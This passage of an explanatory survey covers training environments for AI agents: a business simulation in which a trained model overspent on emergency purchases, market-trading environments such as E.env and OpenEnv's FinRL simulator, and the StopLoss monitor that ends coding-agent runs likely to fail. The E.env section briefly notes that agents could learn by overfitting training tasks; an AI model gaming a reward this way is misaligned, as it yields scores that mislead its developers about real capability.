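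To keep the promise to customers, the trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with $4,190 for Astra. About 90% of the trained model's spending was on goods it could have bought earlier from wholesalers on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average, while suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. The researchers think the cap on stock in their own instructions contributed to this.

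The emergency purchases also used up cash. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the business at some point couldn't afford the cover it had promised. In supplier-shock quarters, the model recorded that its main supplier was cancelling 15% to 20% of orders, yet that supplier's share of the model's orders rose from 67% to 75%. The only reliable alternatives took two days to deliver, so switching would have required the model to hold more stock. On the fifth business, where another supplier could deliver in one day, the model switched.

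### Market environments without published results

Other companies offer environments based on financial markets. In *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, on its website, the startup E.env promises tasks made from real market data, in which agents build trading strategies and the effects of a decision unfold over 96 hours. It argues that such tasks will stay hard because successful strategies stop working as others copy them. That is reasonable for live markets, but a fixed set of old prices doesn't become harder when a model learns to trade it, so the company would have to keep adding new data.

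E.env has not yet shown that its environments improve a model. In an August 2026 Hacker News discussion, its founders wrote that agents could learn by overfitting the training tasks, but that "we do not yet have full post train runs". Overfitting means doing well on the training tasks in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Such learning shows that the reward can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model has learned to trade or handle a drawdown.

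The founders also wrote that they hide names and dates and "neutralise" returns, so that models can't rely on remembered prices. In finance, neutralising usually means subtracting the movement of the whole market. If E.env does this, a crash in which every share falls by 20% would appear as no loss, so an agent could not learn from it how to respond to a market-wide drawdown. The founders say their transformations preserve measures of profit, but they have not published enough detail to show whether E.env removes market-wide losses.

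OpenEnv, a collection of open-source training environments, includes a stock-trading simulator based on the FinRL library. According to Hugging Face's *FinRL Environment*, the agent receives its cash, holdings, share prices and technical indicators as a list of numbers. It responds with a number from −1 to 1 for each stock and gets a reward after every step. The default data are synthetic, and the example trains a small neural network, not a language model.

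The documentation explains how to run the simulator but reports no training results. The listed inputs, like those of Yerra and Allam's trader, leave out the account's peak, which a drawdown penalty would require. A language model would need the numbers converted into text.

### StopLoss and wasted effort

Coding agents often keep working on tasks they will fail, and every step costs money. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) trained a small monitor to end such runs early. The coding agent itself is not trained and does not choose to stop.

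To make training data, the researchers labelled the earlier steps of finished runs by how each run ended. Steps from failed runs got the label "abort", and most steps from successful runs got "continue". In the main version, the monitor is a group of five small language models. At step 5 and every third step after that, it reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the probability that "abort" is the right label. If the average estimate passes a threshold, the run ends. The researchers set the threshold to stop no more than 5% of a separate set of successful runs.

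They then replayed finished runs by two coding agents on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, to see what the monitor would have saved.

| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 |
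| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 |

For Luna on Pro, the monitor cut total spending by about 45%, but it stopped more successful runs than failing ones and lost 28% of the successes instead of the intended 5%. The cost per solved task still fell because spending dropped by more than the number of solved tasks. This would suit an owner with plenty of other tasks to try, but not one who needs a particular bug fixed. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro gave the monitor more chances to stop a good run by mistake.

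In general, the monitor lowers the cost per solved task if

share of spending saved > monitoring cost as a share of spending + share of successes lost

The monitor's low price helps it meet this condition. Watching all of Luna's runs on the Verified tasks cost 44 cents. Using the larger model GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 that the runs themselves would have cost in full.

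A monitor may also be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the attempts and always predicts failure for the second task looks very accurate overall, but it can't identify which attempts at either task will fail.

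When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their simulations, stopping runs early helped solve more tasks on a fixed budget only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. They did not test StopLoss, and they measured tasks solved within a budget instead of cost per solved task, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But if StopLoss mostly detects hard tasks, skipping those tasks could save more than stopping them partway.

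*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a similar monitor and gives the agent a fresh attempt after a stopped run. *Termination Lag* (2026) studies the opposite kind of waste, in which an agent keeps working after it has solved the task.

Despite its name, StopLoss deals with wasted effort rather than losses in an account. The coding agent has no balance to win back or stake to raise, and a failed run doesn't leave it with less money for the next one. The study provides evidence about when to halt, but it can't show how an agent would behave in a drawdown.

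Applying the same method to trading would also be harder. A coding run fails when its program doesn't pass the tests, but final profit is a poor measure of the quality of trading decisions. A monitor trained on it would learn to treat good decisions as reasons to stop when the account lost money through bad luck.
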